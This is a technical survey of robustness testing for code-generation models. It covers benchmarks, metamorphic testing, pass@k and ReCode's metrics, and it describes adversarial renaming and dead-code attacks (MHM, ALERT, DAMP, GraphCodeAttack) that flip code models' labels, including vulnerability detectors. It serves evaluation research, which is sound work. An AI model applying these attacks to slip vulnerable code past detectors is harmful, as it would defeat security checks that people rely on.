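# Robustness testing of code-generation models: what evaluations exist and what is missing

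## Code models, their tasks and how a robustness test works

Code-generation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Code Llama, are neural networks that write computer programs or text about programs. Programmers use them to turn a plain-language description into a function, finish a half-written line, draft tests and explain code. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a renamed variable or a reworded request. A robustness test makes such a change, called a perturbation, and checks whether the output is still correct.

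A small change to a program can greatly affect a model's score. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks for code models, replaced the function and variable names in a set of Python programs with neutral placeholders, which left the programs' behavior unchanged. The score of CodeBERT, a widely used model, on finding the program that matches a description fell from 0.869 to 0.507, on a scale where 1 means that the right program always ranks first. Part of the drop may reflect lost information rather than a brittle model, since names carry information and a human searcher would also struggle with a function called "func". Much of the difficulty in this field lies in deciding which changes should not affect a model's score.

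### Three architectures

An encoder-only model reads a whole input at once and turns it into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the input. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained such a model, *CodeBERT*, with 125 million parameters. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in pairs of code and documentation and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. They also trained it to spot tokens that a simpler model had swapped in. The model's output for a special token at the front of the input represents the whole sequence, and a small classifier converts that output into a label such as "vulnerable" or "safe".

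Encoder-only models have no decoder, the component that produces output, so Feng and colleagues had to attach one to generate documentation. *Domain Adaptation for Code Model-based Unit Test Case Generation* (2023) points out that a decoder added in this way gains nothing from pre-training. This is the main reason encoder-only models mostly label code.

Decoder-only models generate text or code one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and they are trained on the same task of predicting the next token. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub and named the result Codex. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, likewise trained Meta's general model Llama 2 further on code, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Strict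 left-to-right generation is awkward when a programmer is working in the middle of a file. For every size except 34 billion, Rozière and colleagues therefore split training documents into a beginning, a middle and an end and moved the middle to the last position, so that the model learned to fill a gap using the text on both sides.

Encoder-decoder models, such as CodeT5 and PLBART, encode an input and generate an output from it. CodeT5 learned by restoring hidden stretches of code. It also learned to mark which tokens are identifiers (the names a programmer chooses) and to recover masked identifiers (*A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence*, 2024). Wang, Le and colleagues (2023) argue in *CodeT5+* that restoring short hidden stretches prepares a model poorly for writing whole programs, and they added next-token prediction to the training of CodeT5's successor.

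The baselines in CodeXGLUE divide tasks in the same way. Lu and colleagues used CodeBERT for clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing), defect detection and code search. They used a GPT-style model for code completion and for generating code from text, and an encoder-decoder for bug repair, translation between languages and summarization. The division isn't strict, since a GPT model can also be used to classify code, but it shaped what robustness researchers measured on each kind of model.

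### The writing tasks

The most familiar benchmarks for code models test writing code from a description. One of them, HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues built to evaluate Codex, has 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, parameters and docstring (the plain-language description at the top of a Python function). Hidden unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then run the model's function and compare its results with the expected ones. The team wrote the problems by hand because the model was trained on code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many public exercises.

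MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and less polished. Austin, Odena and colleagues collected its 974 problems from crowd workers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). A typical problem is one sentence long and has three tests, which the model sees in the prompt. The average reference solution is 6.8 lines long.

Both datasets are now old, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on the quality of generated code, treats their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, only as "legacy anchors" for comparison with earlier results. Problems and solutions have also leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this contamination has worsened sharply and affects even models that have had only pre-training. Many robustness tests perturb these same problems, so a model may have seen the original but not the rewritten version.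 A lower score on the rewritten version can then mean that the model had memorised the original answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence of this from program repair, where falls in score correlated with signs that the model had memorised the code.

Four other tasks matter here. In code completion, the model continues an unfinished program, often by a single line. In CodeXGLUE's Python set, it reads about 489 tokens on average and has to write fewer than seven. In unit-test generation, the model reads a given function and writes checks for it. In comment generation, also called code summarisation, it describes code in plain language. In repository repair, it fixes a fault somewhere in a whole software project, usually as an agent using a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. The best score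 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks, had reached 97% by September 2026.

### One function, four rewrites

Consider a function that counts the long words in a list:

```python
def count_long(words, n):
    """Return how many strings in the list words have more than n characters."""
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > n:
            total = total + 1
    return total
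```

The function returns 2 when called with the list ["a", "tree", "house"] and the number 3. A tester can rename the variable `total` to `VAR_0` wherever it occurs. The name does not affect the computation, so the changed function must return the same value as the original for every input.

The tester can also replace the `for` loop with a `while` loop:

```python
    i = 0
    while i < len(words):
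        w = words[i]
        if len(w) > n:
            total = total + 1
        i = i + 1
```

The order of the words and the final count should stay the same. Dead code, meaning code that never runs, is a third possibility:

```python
    if False:
        total = total - 1
```

Python never runs the indented line, so the result cannot change. All three are semantics-preserving transformations, which are rewrites of code that leave its behaviour unchanged.

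Rewording the docstring, for example to "Count the strings in the list `words` that are longer than `n` characters", changes no code. The new wording should keep the meaning of the request, so that the same set of programs counts as correct.

The text of a correct output can change when the tester edits the prompt. Suppose the prompt stops after the `for` line and the model has to write the rest. If the tester has renamed `total` to `VAR_0`, a correct continuation must use `VAR_0`, and one that still adds to `total` will crash. Labelling tasks are simpler because the label should stay the same.

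Such guarantees hold only under certain conditions. The `while` version works because `words` is a list, but Python's `for` loop also accepts streams of values that have no length, and the rewritten function fails on those. There is no mechanical check that a reworded docstring keeps its meaning. In ReCode, a robustness benchmark by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), one automatic synonym replacement turned a request for words that "are at least 4 characters long in a string" into words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A programmer could guess the intent, but the change replaced the technical term "string" with a word that isn't one. Austin and colleagues edited unclear MBPP problems by hand, and their model's success rose from 63% to 79% on 100 problems that appear in both versions. That gain isn't evidence of poor robustness, because the edits removed real ambiguity and sometimes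 changed what the problem asked for.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), Asgari, de Koning and colleagues sorted 121 code transformations from 45 studies into families. They did not count rewordings of plain-language requests.

| Family | Example | Share of the 45 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | `total` becomes `VAR_0` | 86.5% |
| Dead code insertion | an `if False` block | 64.5% |
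| Control flow | `for` becomes `while` | 58% |
| Data | `8` becomes `2 * 4` | about half |
| Small syntactic edits | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` | 36% |
| Function structure | an expression moves into a new function | 24.5% |
| Comments | a comment disappears or moves | under 10% |
| Library calls | C's `printf` gives way to C++'s `cout` | 6% |

Renaming is probably the most common change in the table because it is easy to automate and lets the tester choose almost any new name. Changes to comments or library calls, which programmers make all the time, are the rarest.

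### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's outputs on related inputs have the relation they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it for ordinary software. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, and a program that gives two different distances has a bug.

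Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call the original input the source test case and the transformed one the follow-up test case. Applied to a code model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a transformation, and state what relation should hold between the two outputs.
2. Apply it to an existing input, checking that the result is still valid code or a faithful rewording.
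3. Run the model on the original and on the transformed input.
4. Compare the outputs. If the relation fails, the model has failed the test.

To test a defect detector, the tester only has to check whether the label changed. Two generated programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing, so testing a model that writes programs means comparing what the programs do, usually by running both. A model that makes the same mistake on both inputs still passes this comparison, so researchers who want to know whether the output stayed correct need an independent way to judge it.

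### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It distinguishes oracles that come from a formal specification, oracles that testers derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or a metamorphic relation, and implicit oracles, such as the rule that a program should not crash. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

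The writing tasks differ greatly in what they offer:

| Task | Usual oracle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a description | Unit tests | Tests miss some errors |
| Code completion | The line the programmer originally wrote, or unit tests | Another line may be equally right |
| Unit-test generation | Running the new tests on correct code and on code with planted bugs | The supposedly correct code may be wrong |
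| Comment generation | A reference comment, or a human or model judge | Good comments can share few words |
| Repository repair | The project's own tests | Tests may miss errors or reject valid fixes |

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether the program is correct. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI scored Codex's HumanEval solutions with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. They judged programs by running them instead.

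Unit tests are better, but they can still pass incorrect programs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests about eighty-fold, to an average of 764 per problem, to create HumanEval+. Scores across 26 models fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the metric, and some models changed rank. In one problem, ChatGPT had to return the elements shared by two lists, in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. The original tests missed the fault, but a new test with the numbers 6, 8 and 1 in both lists exposed it.

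Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI audited some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct submissions. Both kinds of error distort robustness results, because lenient tests miss subtle bugs that appear when a prompt is reworded, and overly strict tests count a different valid solution as a failure.

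### pass@k, greedy decoding and sampling

The standard score for generated programs is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the unit tests. The tester generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

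Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, the share that passed. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a simpler estimate, which treats 0.3 as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.7⁵ (about 0.832), is biased. They used 200 programs per problem to keep their pass@k estimates steady.

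Differences among the generated programs depend on decoding, the rule for turning the model's probabilities into tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same program each time. Sampling draws each token at random, weighted by its probability. When the temperature setting is near 0, the most probable tokens dominate, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, often 0.95.

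The best temperature depends on k. For one Codex model, a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100, because a hundred varied attempts are more likely to include a success than a hundred near-copies. Rozière and colleagues measured pass@1 with greedy decoding and pass@100 at temperature 0.8, and the smallest Code Llama scored 33.5% on the first and 85.9% on the second on HumanEval. Papers still use different settings. On HumanEval+, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) generates one program per problem with greedy decoding, while *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* averages four samples at temperature 0.2.

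These choices matter more in a robustness test than in an ordinary one. If a model solves a problem in half of its samples and a perturbation has no effect, a tester who draws one sample per prompt will still see a right answer turn wrong a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding removes that noise, but it shows only one program per prompt. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can change which one the model picks, and the result looks the same as a real loss of ability. Drawing several samples for both versions of the prompt would distinguish the two cases, but would take more compute.

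### Robustness, accuracy and the worst input

A more accurate model can be less robust. If one model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 60 of the rewritten ones, it loses a third of its successes, while a model that solves 40 and 39 loses almost none. The overall score can also hide changes, because it stays the same if 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right. So *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write formal checks for hardware designs, counts right-to-wrong changes separately. Robust pass, a measure from ReCode, counts a sample only if it is correct on every perturbed version of the prompt. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that some permitted perturbation turns wrong.

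The word "some" in that last definition allows a tester either to pick perturbations at random or to search for the one that does the most harm. If each possible new name for a variable has an independent 2% chance of breaking a model's answer to a problem, a single random renaming will find a failure 2% of the time, while a search through 200 names will find one about 98% of the time. The random figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user will encounter than to what an attacker could achieve. The search figure is more useful for judging attacks, but it depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows.

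Asgari and colleagues describe two main ways to search for perturbations. Evolutionary methods keep the perturbations that most reduce the model's confidence or score, combine and alter them, and test the results. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal parameters to calculate which tokens affect the output most, then change those tokens. Wang and colleagues left both out of ReCode because, they argued, edits found by search are hard to keep natural and often need more computing power. Outsiders who test a commercial GPT model can't use gradients because they see only its outputs, so they have to search by trial and error.

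## How encoder-based models are tested

Much of the early work on searching for damaging perturbations dealt with models that label code, and CodeBERT became a standard target. A tester trains such a model for one labelling task, collects programs that it labels correctly, and rewrites each program without changing its behaviour until the model's label changes or the search runs out of attempts. The success rates below date from 2019 to 2023 and come from small models, nearly all far smaller than the smallest Code Llama, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

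### Clone detection as an example

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, ran this experiment on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also learns from data flow, meaning which variables pass their values to which. One task was clone detection, which is deciding whether two pieces of code perform the same function. They took a balanced set of matching and non-matching pairs of Java methods from BigCloneBench, a large collection of such pairs, and fine-tuned each model (trained it further for this task) on 90,102 of them. On 4,000 test pairs, CodeBERT was right 96.97% of the time and GraphCodeBERT 97.36%.

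Suppose the `for` and `while` versions of `count_long` are one of the pairs, and the model correctly labels them as clones. The tester renames `total` to `found` in one version and queries the model again. The two functions still do the same thing, so the label should still be "clone". If the model gives the opposite label, the attack has succeeded; otherwise, the tester tries another name or renames `words` as well.

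Let X be the set of test inputs that the model M labels correctly and that have at least one local variable to rename, and let x′ be the rewritten version of x that the search produces. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (number of x in X with M(x′) ≠ M(x)) / (number of x in X)

Yang and colleagues' search method, ALERT, which renames variables, flipped 27.79% of CodeBERT's correct clone labels and 7.96% of GraphCodeBERT's. Assuming nearly every test pair had a variable to rename, accuracy under attack was about 70% for CodeBERT and 90% for GraphCodeBERT, although their ordinary accuracy differed by at most half a point. GraphCodeBERT's advantage did not extend to the team's other two tasks, spotting vulnerable code and identifying a program's author, where ALERT succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT.

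### Searching for the right name

A function with five variables and a thousand candidate names for each has about 10¹⁵ possible renamings, too many to try them all. The simplest option is to try random names and check only whether the model's predicted label changes. Most methods also use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the correct label. A new name that lowers the confidence is progress even if the predicted label hasn't changed yet.

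Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced a method of this kind, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier or MHM. It picks a variable at random, picks a new name at random from a large vocabulary, and measures the model's confidence before (C) and after (C′). It then keeps the new name with probability

min(1, (1 − C′) / (1 − C))

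If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 2 and MHM always keeps the new name. If confidence rises to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM keeps the new name half the time. Sometimes keeping a worse name lets the search escape from a combination of names that no single renaming would improve.

The team tested two models that identify which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves. The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads tokens in sequence, while ASTNN reads a program's syntax tree. For each model, the team used 1,000 programs that it had classified correctly. MHM changed the LSTM's label for 71.3% of its programs and ASTNN's for 92.1%, even though ASTNN was more accurate (98.2% against 92.9%). An attack designed for natural language changed the LSTM's label for 92.5% of programs, but only about one in nine of those rewrites was still valid code.

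One successful edit renamed `sushu`, the romanised Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. The original name was a good clue to the exercise, and a model that relied on it was using a real pattern in its training data, but the name has no effect on what the program does.

Yang and colleagues objected that many of MHM's names would look absurd to a programmer. In one C function, MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Such a name also splits into many tokens, which changes the model's input far more than a single ordinary word would. ALERT looks for more natural names, in four steps:

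1. Hide each occurrence of a variable and have the pretrained CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT propose 60 names that fit the context. Keep the 30 whose representations are closest to the original's.
2. Replace each variable with an "unknown" marker and record how far the model's confidence falls, summed over all occurrences. Variables with the largest totals come first.
3. Work through the variables in that order, trying every candidate name. Stop if the label flips. Otherwise keep the name that lowers confidence most and go on to the next variable.
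4. If this greedy search fails, start a genetic search, an evolutionary method that works on whole sets of renamings.

The genetic search helps because a name that looks best on its own may not belong to the best combination. The search raised the attack's success rate against CodeBERT on clone detection from 23.20% to 27.79%. Four experienced programmers also rated how natural the new names looked in 100 C functions, on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2.

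A tester who has the model's parameters can calculate which name to try. This is the approach of Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, whose method is called DAMP. In training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to its parameters and adjusts them to reduce the error. DAMP leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to a variable's name. It represents the name as a vector v with one position for every name in the vocabulary, holding 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. One step is

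v′ = v + η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y)

where J is the error, θ the parameters, c the code, y the correct label and η the size of the step. The result is not a name, but its largest entry marks the name that should increase the error most. The tester makes the substitution, checks the label and repeats the step if necessary. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the tester puts that answer in place of y and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it.

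DAMP worked best on code2vec, which suggests a name for a Java method from its body. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` in a sorting method changed the model's suggestion from "sort", with 98.54% confidence, to "contains", with 99.97%. DAMP flipped 94% of code2vec's correct predictions, while random names flipped 65.9% in the same number of attempts. DAMP succeeded much less often on two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which predict the missing variable in C# code. Yefet and colleagues point out that code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, while the graph networks choose among at most five variables.

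| Search | Access it needs | Models in the original experiment | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random renaming | Labels only | code2vec | 65.9% |
| MHM | Confidence scores | LSTM, ASTNN | 71.3%, 92.1% |
| ALERT | Confidence scores | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 27.8%, 8.0% (clone detection) |
| DAMP | Gradients | code2vec, GGNN, GNN-FiLM | 94%, 42%, 16% |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and tasks differ. DAMP can't run on CodeBERT without modification because, as Yang and colleagues explain, it needs one vector position per name and CodeBERT splits names into fragments. Gradients can still help in other ways. For example, Asgari and colleagues describe an extension of MHM that uses them to choose new names.

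Yefet and colleagues also describe how an attacker could work without the target model's gradients. The attacker could collect labels from the target, train an imitation of it, find harmful names on the imitation and try them on the target. But Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that harmful names carried over between models trained on the same data, so their results give this approach little support.

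### Dead code and edited tokens

Later attacks went beyond renaming. CARROT, from 2022, also inserts dead code from handwritten patterns such as `while(false)`. Its renaming step uses gradients, although some later papers treat CARROT as an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the handwritten patterns with ones taken from data. Its method, GraphCodeAttack, looks for syntax-tree fragments that occur mostly with one predicted label. A language model turns a fragment into concrete code, and the attack inserts that code as dead code next to a statement that strongly affects the prediction. When GraphCodeBERT had to identify a program's author, the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for ALERT and 59.8% for CARROT. The review *Security of Language Models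 for Code* (2024) also describes RNNS, a renaming attack that beat MHM and ALERT on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 while making smaller changes.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) applied the same kind of search to models that generate code or text, testing them on translation between Java and C#, bug repair and code summarization. It hides each input token in turn to measure how far the model's scores for its output fall. It then replaces the most influential tokens with suggestions from CodeBERT, or adds or removes an operator. In translation, changing an average of 2.55 tokens per program lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference program, from 73.99 to 61.72. Jha and Reddy counted 89.3% of these attacks as successful.

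That figure is weak evidence about robustness because the edits, which resemble typing errors, may change what the program does. If an edit turns a plus sign into a minus sign, a good translator should reproduce the minus sign, but its output will then match the old reference less closely. The fall in CodeBLEU therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and its correct translations of altered programs.

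### Five attacks on three models

By 2023 there were many attacks, but they had been tested on different models and data. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five of them on the same three models: the encoder-only CodeBERT, the decoder-only CodeGPT (the GPT-style baseline from CodeXGLUE) and the encoder-decoder PLBART. It tested each model on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. The study drew 4,000 test programs for each task, skipped those that a model already got wrong, and made over 100 million queries in all.

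The attacks included MHM, ALERT, WIR-Random, ACCENT and StyleTransfer. WIR-Random ranks variables by their effect on the model, then tries random names for them. ACCENT picks new names with representations similar to the original's. StyleTransfer changes the structure of the code rather than the names, for example by swapping loop types or adding dead code. On the labelling tasks, an attack succeeded if the label changed. On summaries, it succeeded only if the new summary's BLEU score against the reference fell to 0.

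MHM had the highest average success rate, 57.83%, followed by WIR-Random (38.77%), ACCENT (36.40%), ALERT (20.32%) and StyleTransfer (12.12%). The top two attacks both use random names, and they produced the least natural code. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM may succeed partly because its odd names are unlike the code the model was trained on. If so, its success rate partly reflects how a model reacts to code that hardly anyone would write. ALERT, which restricts the names it uses, still needed the most queries of the five, about 1,946 per program.

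StyleTransfer flipped fewer than 1% of each model's clone labels, while MHM's renamings flipped 44% to 47%, depending on the model. Du and colleagues think StyleTransfer had so little effect because clone detectors see pairs with reordered statements and other structural differences during training. Swapping the loop in the `count_long` example would therefore probably not change its clone label.

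Yang and colleagues found ALERT better than MHM on every task, but they made MHM choose from ALERT's list of natural names. *Security of Language Models for Code* omits this restriction when it reports ALERT's advantage. When Du and colleagues let MHM use any name, it succeeded 47.13% of the time on CodeBERT's clone labels, against 14.48% for ALERT.

Even that 14.48% is only about half of the 27.79% that Yang and colleagues reported for the same attack, model and task, although Du and colleagues reused their filtered dataset and their ALERT settings. Differences in fine-tuning may explain the gap. The dataset can matter much more. On vulnerability detection, ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT 53.62% of the time on functions from two open-source C projects, 4.23% on one Java test suite and 0.14% on another. Before the attack, CodeBERT classified only 63.76% of the C functions correctly, compared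 with 98.70% on the first Java suite. A model that does little better than guessing probably has low confidence in many of its correct answers, so a small change to the code is enough to flip them. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset and the model's original accuracy.

The table gives the success rate for each model and task, averaged over the five attacks.

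| Model | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (encoder-only) | 23.72% | 26.52% | 63.41% | 37.88% |
| CodeGPT (decoder-only) | 21.95% | 16.31% | 38.28% | 25.51% |
| PLBART (encoder-decoder) | 27.51% | 25.05% | 55.06% | 35.87% |

Du and colleagues concluded that CodeGPT was generally more resistant than the other two models. Attacks on it had the lowest success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and task. They also concluded that models were less robust on generation tasks (only summarisation was tested) than on understanding tasks (their term for the two labelling tasks). These findings can look contradictory because CodeGPT is a decoder-only model, and people associate such models with generation.

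CodeGPT has the lowest average rate on every task, and every model has its highest average rate on summaries. These findings are compatible because the first compares models on the same task and the second compares tasks for the same model. CodeGPT's 38.28% on summaries is well below the rates for CodeBERT and PLBART, but higher than any model's average on either labelling task. CodeBERT, which is encoder-only, was also tested on writing summaries, and CodeGPT, which is decoder-only, was also tested on labelling code.

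Neither finding is strong evidence for a general rule. With only one model per architecture, it is unclear whether CodeGPT's resistance came from its decoder-only design or from something else, such as its training data. The comparison between tasks also uses two definitions of success, a flipped label and a BLEU score of 0, which are not equally severe failures.

### Retraining on the attacks

Several teams tried to make models more robust by adding successful attacks to the training data. After Yang and colleagues did this, CodeBERT correctly labelled 87.59% of the ALERT rewrites it had previously mislabelled. Testing only on old rewrites can make a retrained model look safer than it is, because an attacker can search for new ones. When Zhang and colleagues used MHM to search for new attacks on their retrained models, its success rate fell only from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1%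 to 54.7% on ASTNN.

### Why labelling tasks are convenient to test

Because the correct label stays fixed, the tester can check whether an attack has worked by comparing the model's prediction with that label, without running any code or judging any text. The model's confidence in the label guides the search for an attack.

CodeBERT is small enough to run on a single graphics card. A tester with a local copy can read its gradients and query it as often as needed, without fees or provider limits. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, MHM needed an average of 1,884 queries to attack one of CodeBERT's clone-detection predictions, which took less than six minutes.

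## ReCode and the measurement of worst-case correctness

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built the benchmark ReCode in December 2022. ReCode runs the generated programs to test them, since they have no fixed label to compare with. The team rewrote the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP in many ways that should not change the task, and counted a problem as solved only if the program the model generated from each version passed the unit tests. They also released the perturbed datasets and the code that produces them.

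### Four groups of changes

Wang and colleagues put the number of transformations at over 30, though their results tables list 28.

| Group | Transformations | Examples | Versions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | typing errors, synonyms, a change of tense | 38 |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long` | up to 26 |
| Code syntax | 6 | dead code, `for` to `while`, renamed variables | up to 26 |
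| Code format | 6 | blank lines, tabs for spaces, a line split in two | 10 |

ReCode applies each random transformation five times, each time with a different seed (a number that fixes the random choices). It applies deterministic transformations, such as a change to the past tense, only once.

One docstring transformation replaces each character with a similar one 5% of the time. It could turn the description of `count_long` into "Retuen how many strings in the list words havr more than n charactefs". Others swap neighbouring letters, add or delete spaces, capitalise letters at random, or translate the text into German and back.

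A typo in a variable's name could change the task itself. ReCode therefore uses tree-sitter, a source-code parser, to list the function, variable and type names in the prompt and the reference solution. It then leaves those names unchanged in the docstring. In `count_long`, this protects `words` and `n`. Ordinary technical words are protected only if they also occur as names in the code, which is probably why a synonym replacement could turn "string" into "chain" in the example quoted earlier.

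A prompt with only a function's first line and docstring contains no code to restructure, so for the syntax and format groups, Wang and colleagues added the first half of the reference solution, rounded down to whole lines. The model had to write the rest. The body of `count_long` has five lines after the docstring, so its prompt would include the first two and end with `for w in words:`.

Giving a model part of the solution makes the problems easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter decoder-only model specialised for Python, solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the description alone and 54.9% when also given half the solution. Each group of changes therefore needs its own baseline.

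Renaming a variable in the half-written code changes the correct continuation, as in the earlier `VAR_0` example. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later project also from Amazon, calls such a change context-sensitive. ReCode needs no special rule for these cases because its tests run the prompt and the continuation together as one function.

### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

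Suppose a model writes n programs for each of s versions of a problem x. Let rc(x) be the number of positions i, from 1 to n, at which the i-th program is correct for all s versions. Robust Pass puts this count into the usual pass@k formula and averages over all problems:

RP_s@k = average over x of [1 − C(n − rc(x), k) / C(n, k)]

Robust Drop is the relative fall from the ordinary score:

RD_s@k = (pass@k − RP_s@k) / pass@k

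Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. With greedy decoding and one program per prompt, it is

RR_s@1 = (L + G) / N

where N is the number of problems. L is the number that the model solved originally but failed in at least one new version, and G is the number that it failed originally but solved in at least one new version. For sampled programs, the pass@k formula applies to losses and gains separately, and Robust Relative is the sum of the two results.

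The main results use greedy decoding and combine all the transformations in a group. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 original problems, a score of 0.305. With perturbed docstrings, it solved 21 problems in all 38 versions, so its Robust Pass was 21/164, or 0.128. Its Robust Drop was 29/50, or 58%.

The model's Robust Relative was 35.4%, or 58 of 164 problems. If the 21 robust solutions were all among the original 50, the model lost 29 problems and gained 29. The gains are easier to achieve than they look, because one success in 38 attempts is enough.

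Robust Relative can also make a weak model look stable. GPT-J, an older general-purpose model, solved only 20 of the original problems and still solved 6 of them after perturbation, a Robust Drop of 70%. But its Robust Relative was 11%, the lowest of any model in this test, because it had few correct answers to lose and seldom gained new ones.

Robust Pass covers only the altered versions of each prompt, so Robust Drop can be negative. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 problems with the original docstrings and 51 with the docstrings in the future tense, a Robust Drop of −2%.

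### Results for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested nine models: six versions of CodeGen, two of InCoder, and GPT-J. All are now several generations old. The table shows the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, which had the highest Robust Pass in every group on both benchmarks.

| Group | HumanEval: original → robust | Drop | MBPP: original → robust | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.305 → 0.128 | 58.0% | 0.407 → 0.163 | 59.9% |
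| Function name | 0.305 → 0.213 | 30.0% | 0.407 → 0.279 | 31.3% |
| Code syntax | 0.549 → 0.159 | 71.1% | 0.571 → 0.038 | 93.3% |
| Code format | 0.549 → 0.354 | 35.6% | 0.571 → 0.403 | 29.3% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that models were most sensitive to changes in syntax. They also found MBPP harder than HumanEval and attributed this to MBPP's more varied coding style, such as single-space indentation.

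Larger models did better in the worst case but changed more of their answers. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 16-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen, average Robust Pass rose from about 0.17 to 0.22, and average Robust Relative rose from under 30% to about 36%. Wang and colleagues took the rise in Robust Relative as a sign that larger models may overfit. That evidence is weak, because a model that solves more problems has more correct answers that can become wrong. Robust Drop, which accounts for this, averages about 50% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one across the two benchmarks.

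Some very small edits greatly reduced correctness. The 6-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen lost 29% of its successes on MBPP when a blank line was added at the end of the prompt, but only 3% when the blank line was added between the docstring and the code. This may be because the model has to continue directly from the blank line when it comes at the end.

### Dead code and the syntax result

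The number of versions in each group can't explain the syntax result. More versions give a model more chances to fail, but the syntax group has no more versions than the function-name group and fewer than the docstring group. The results for each transformation, shown here as the Robust Drop for CodeGen-16B-mono, do explain it.

| Syntax change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 71.1% | 90.3% |
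| `for` to `while`, or the reverse | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Swapped operands (`a < b` becomes `b > a`) | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Variable renamed to a word that CodeBERT suggests | 5.6% | 10.4% |
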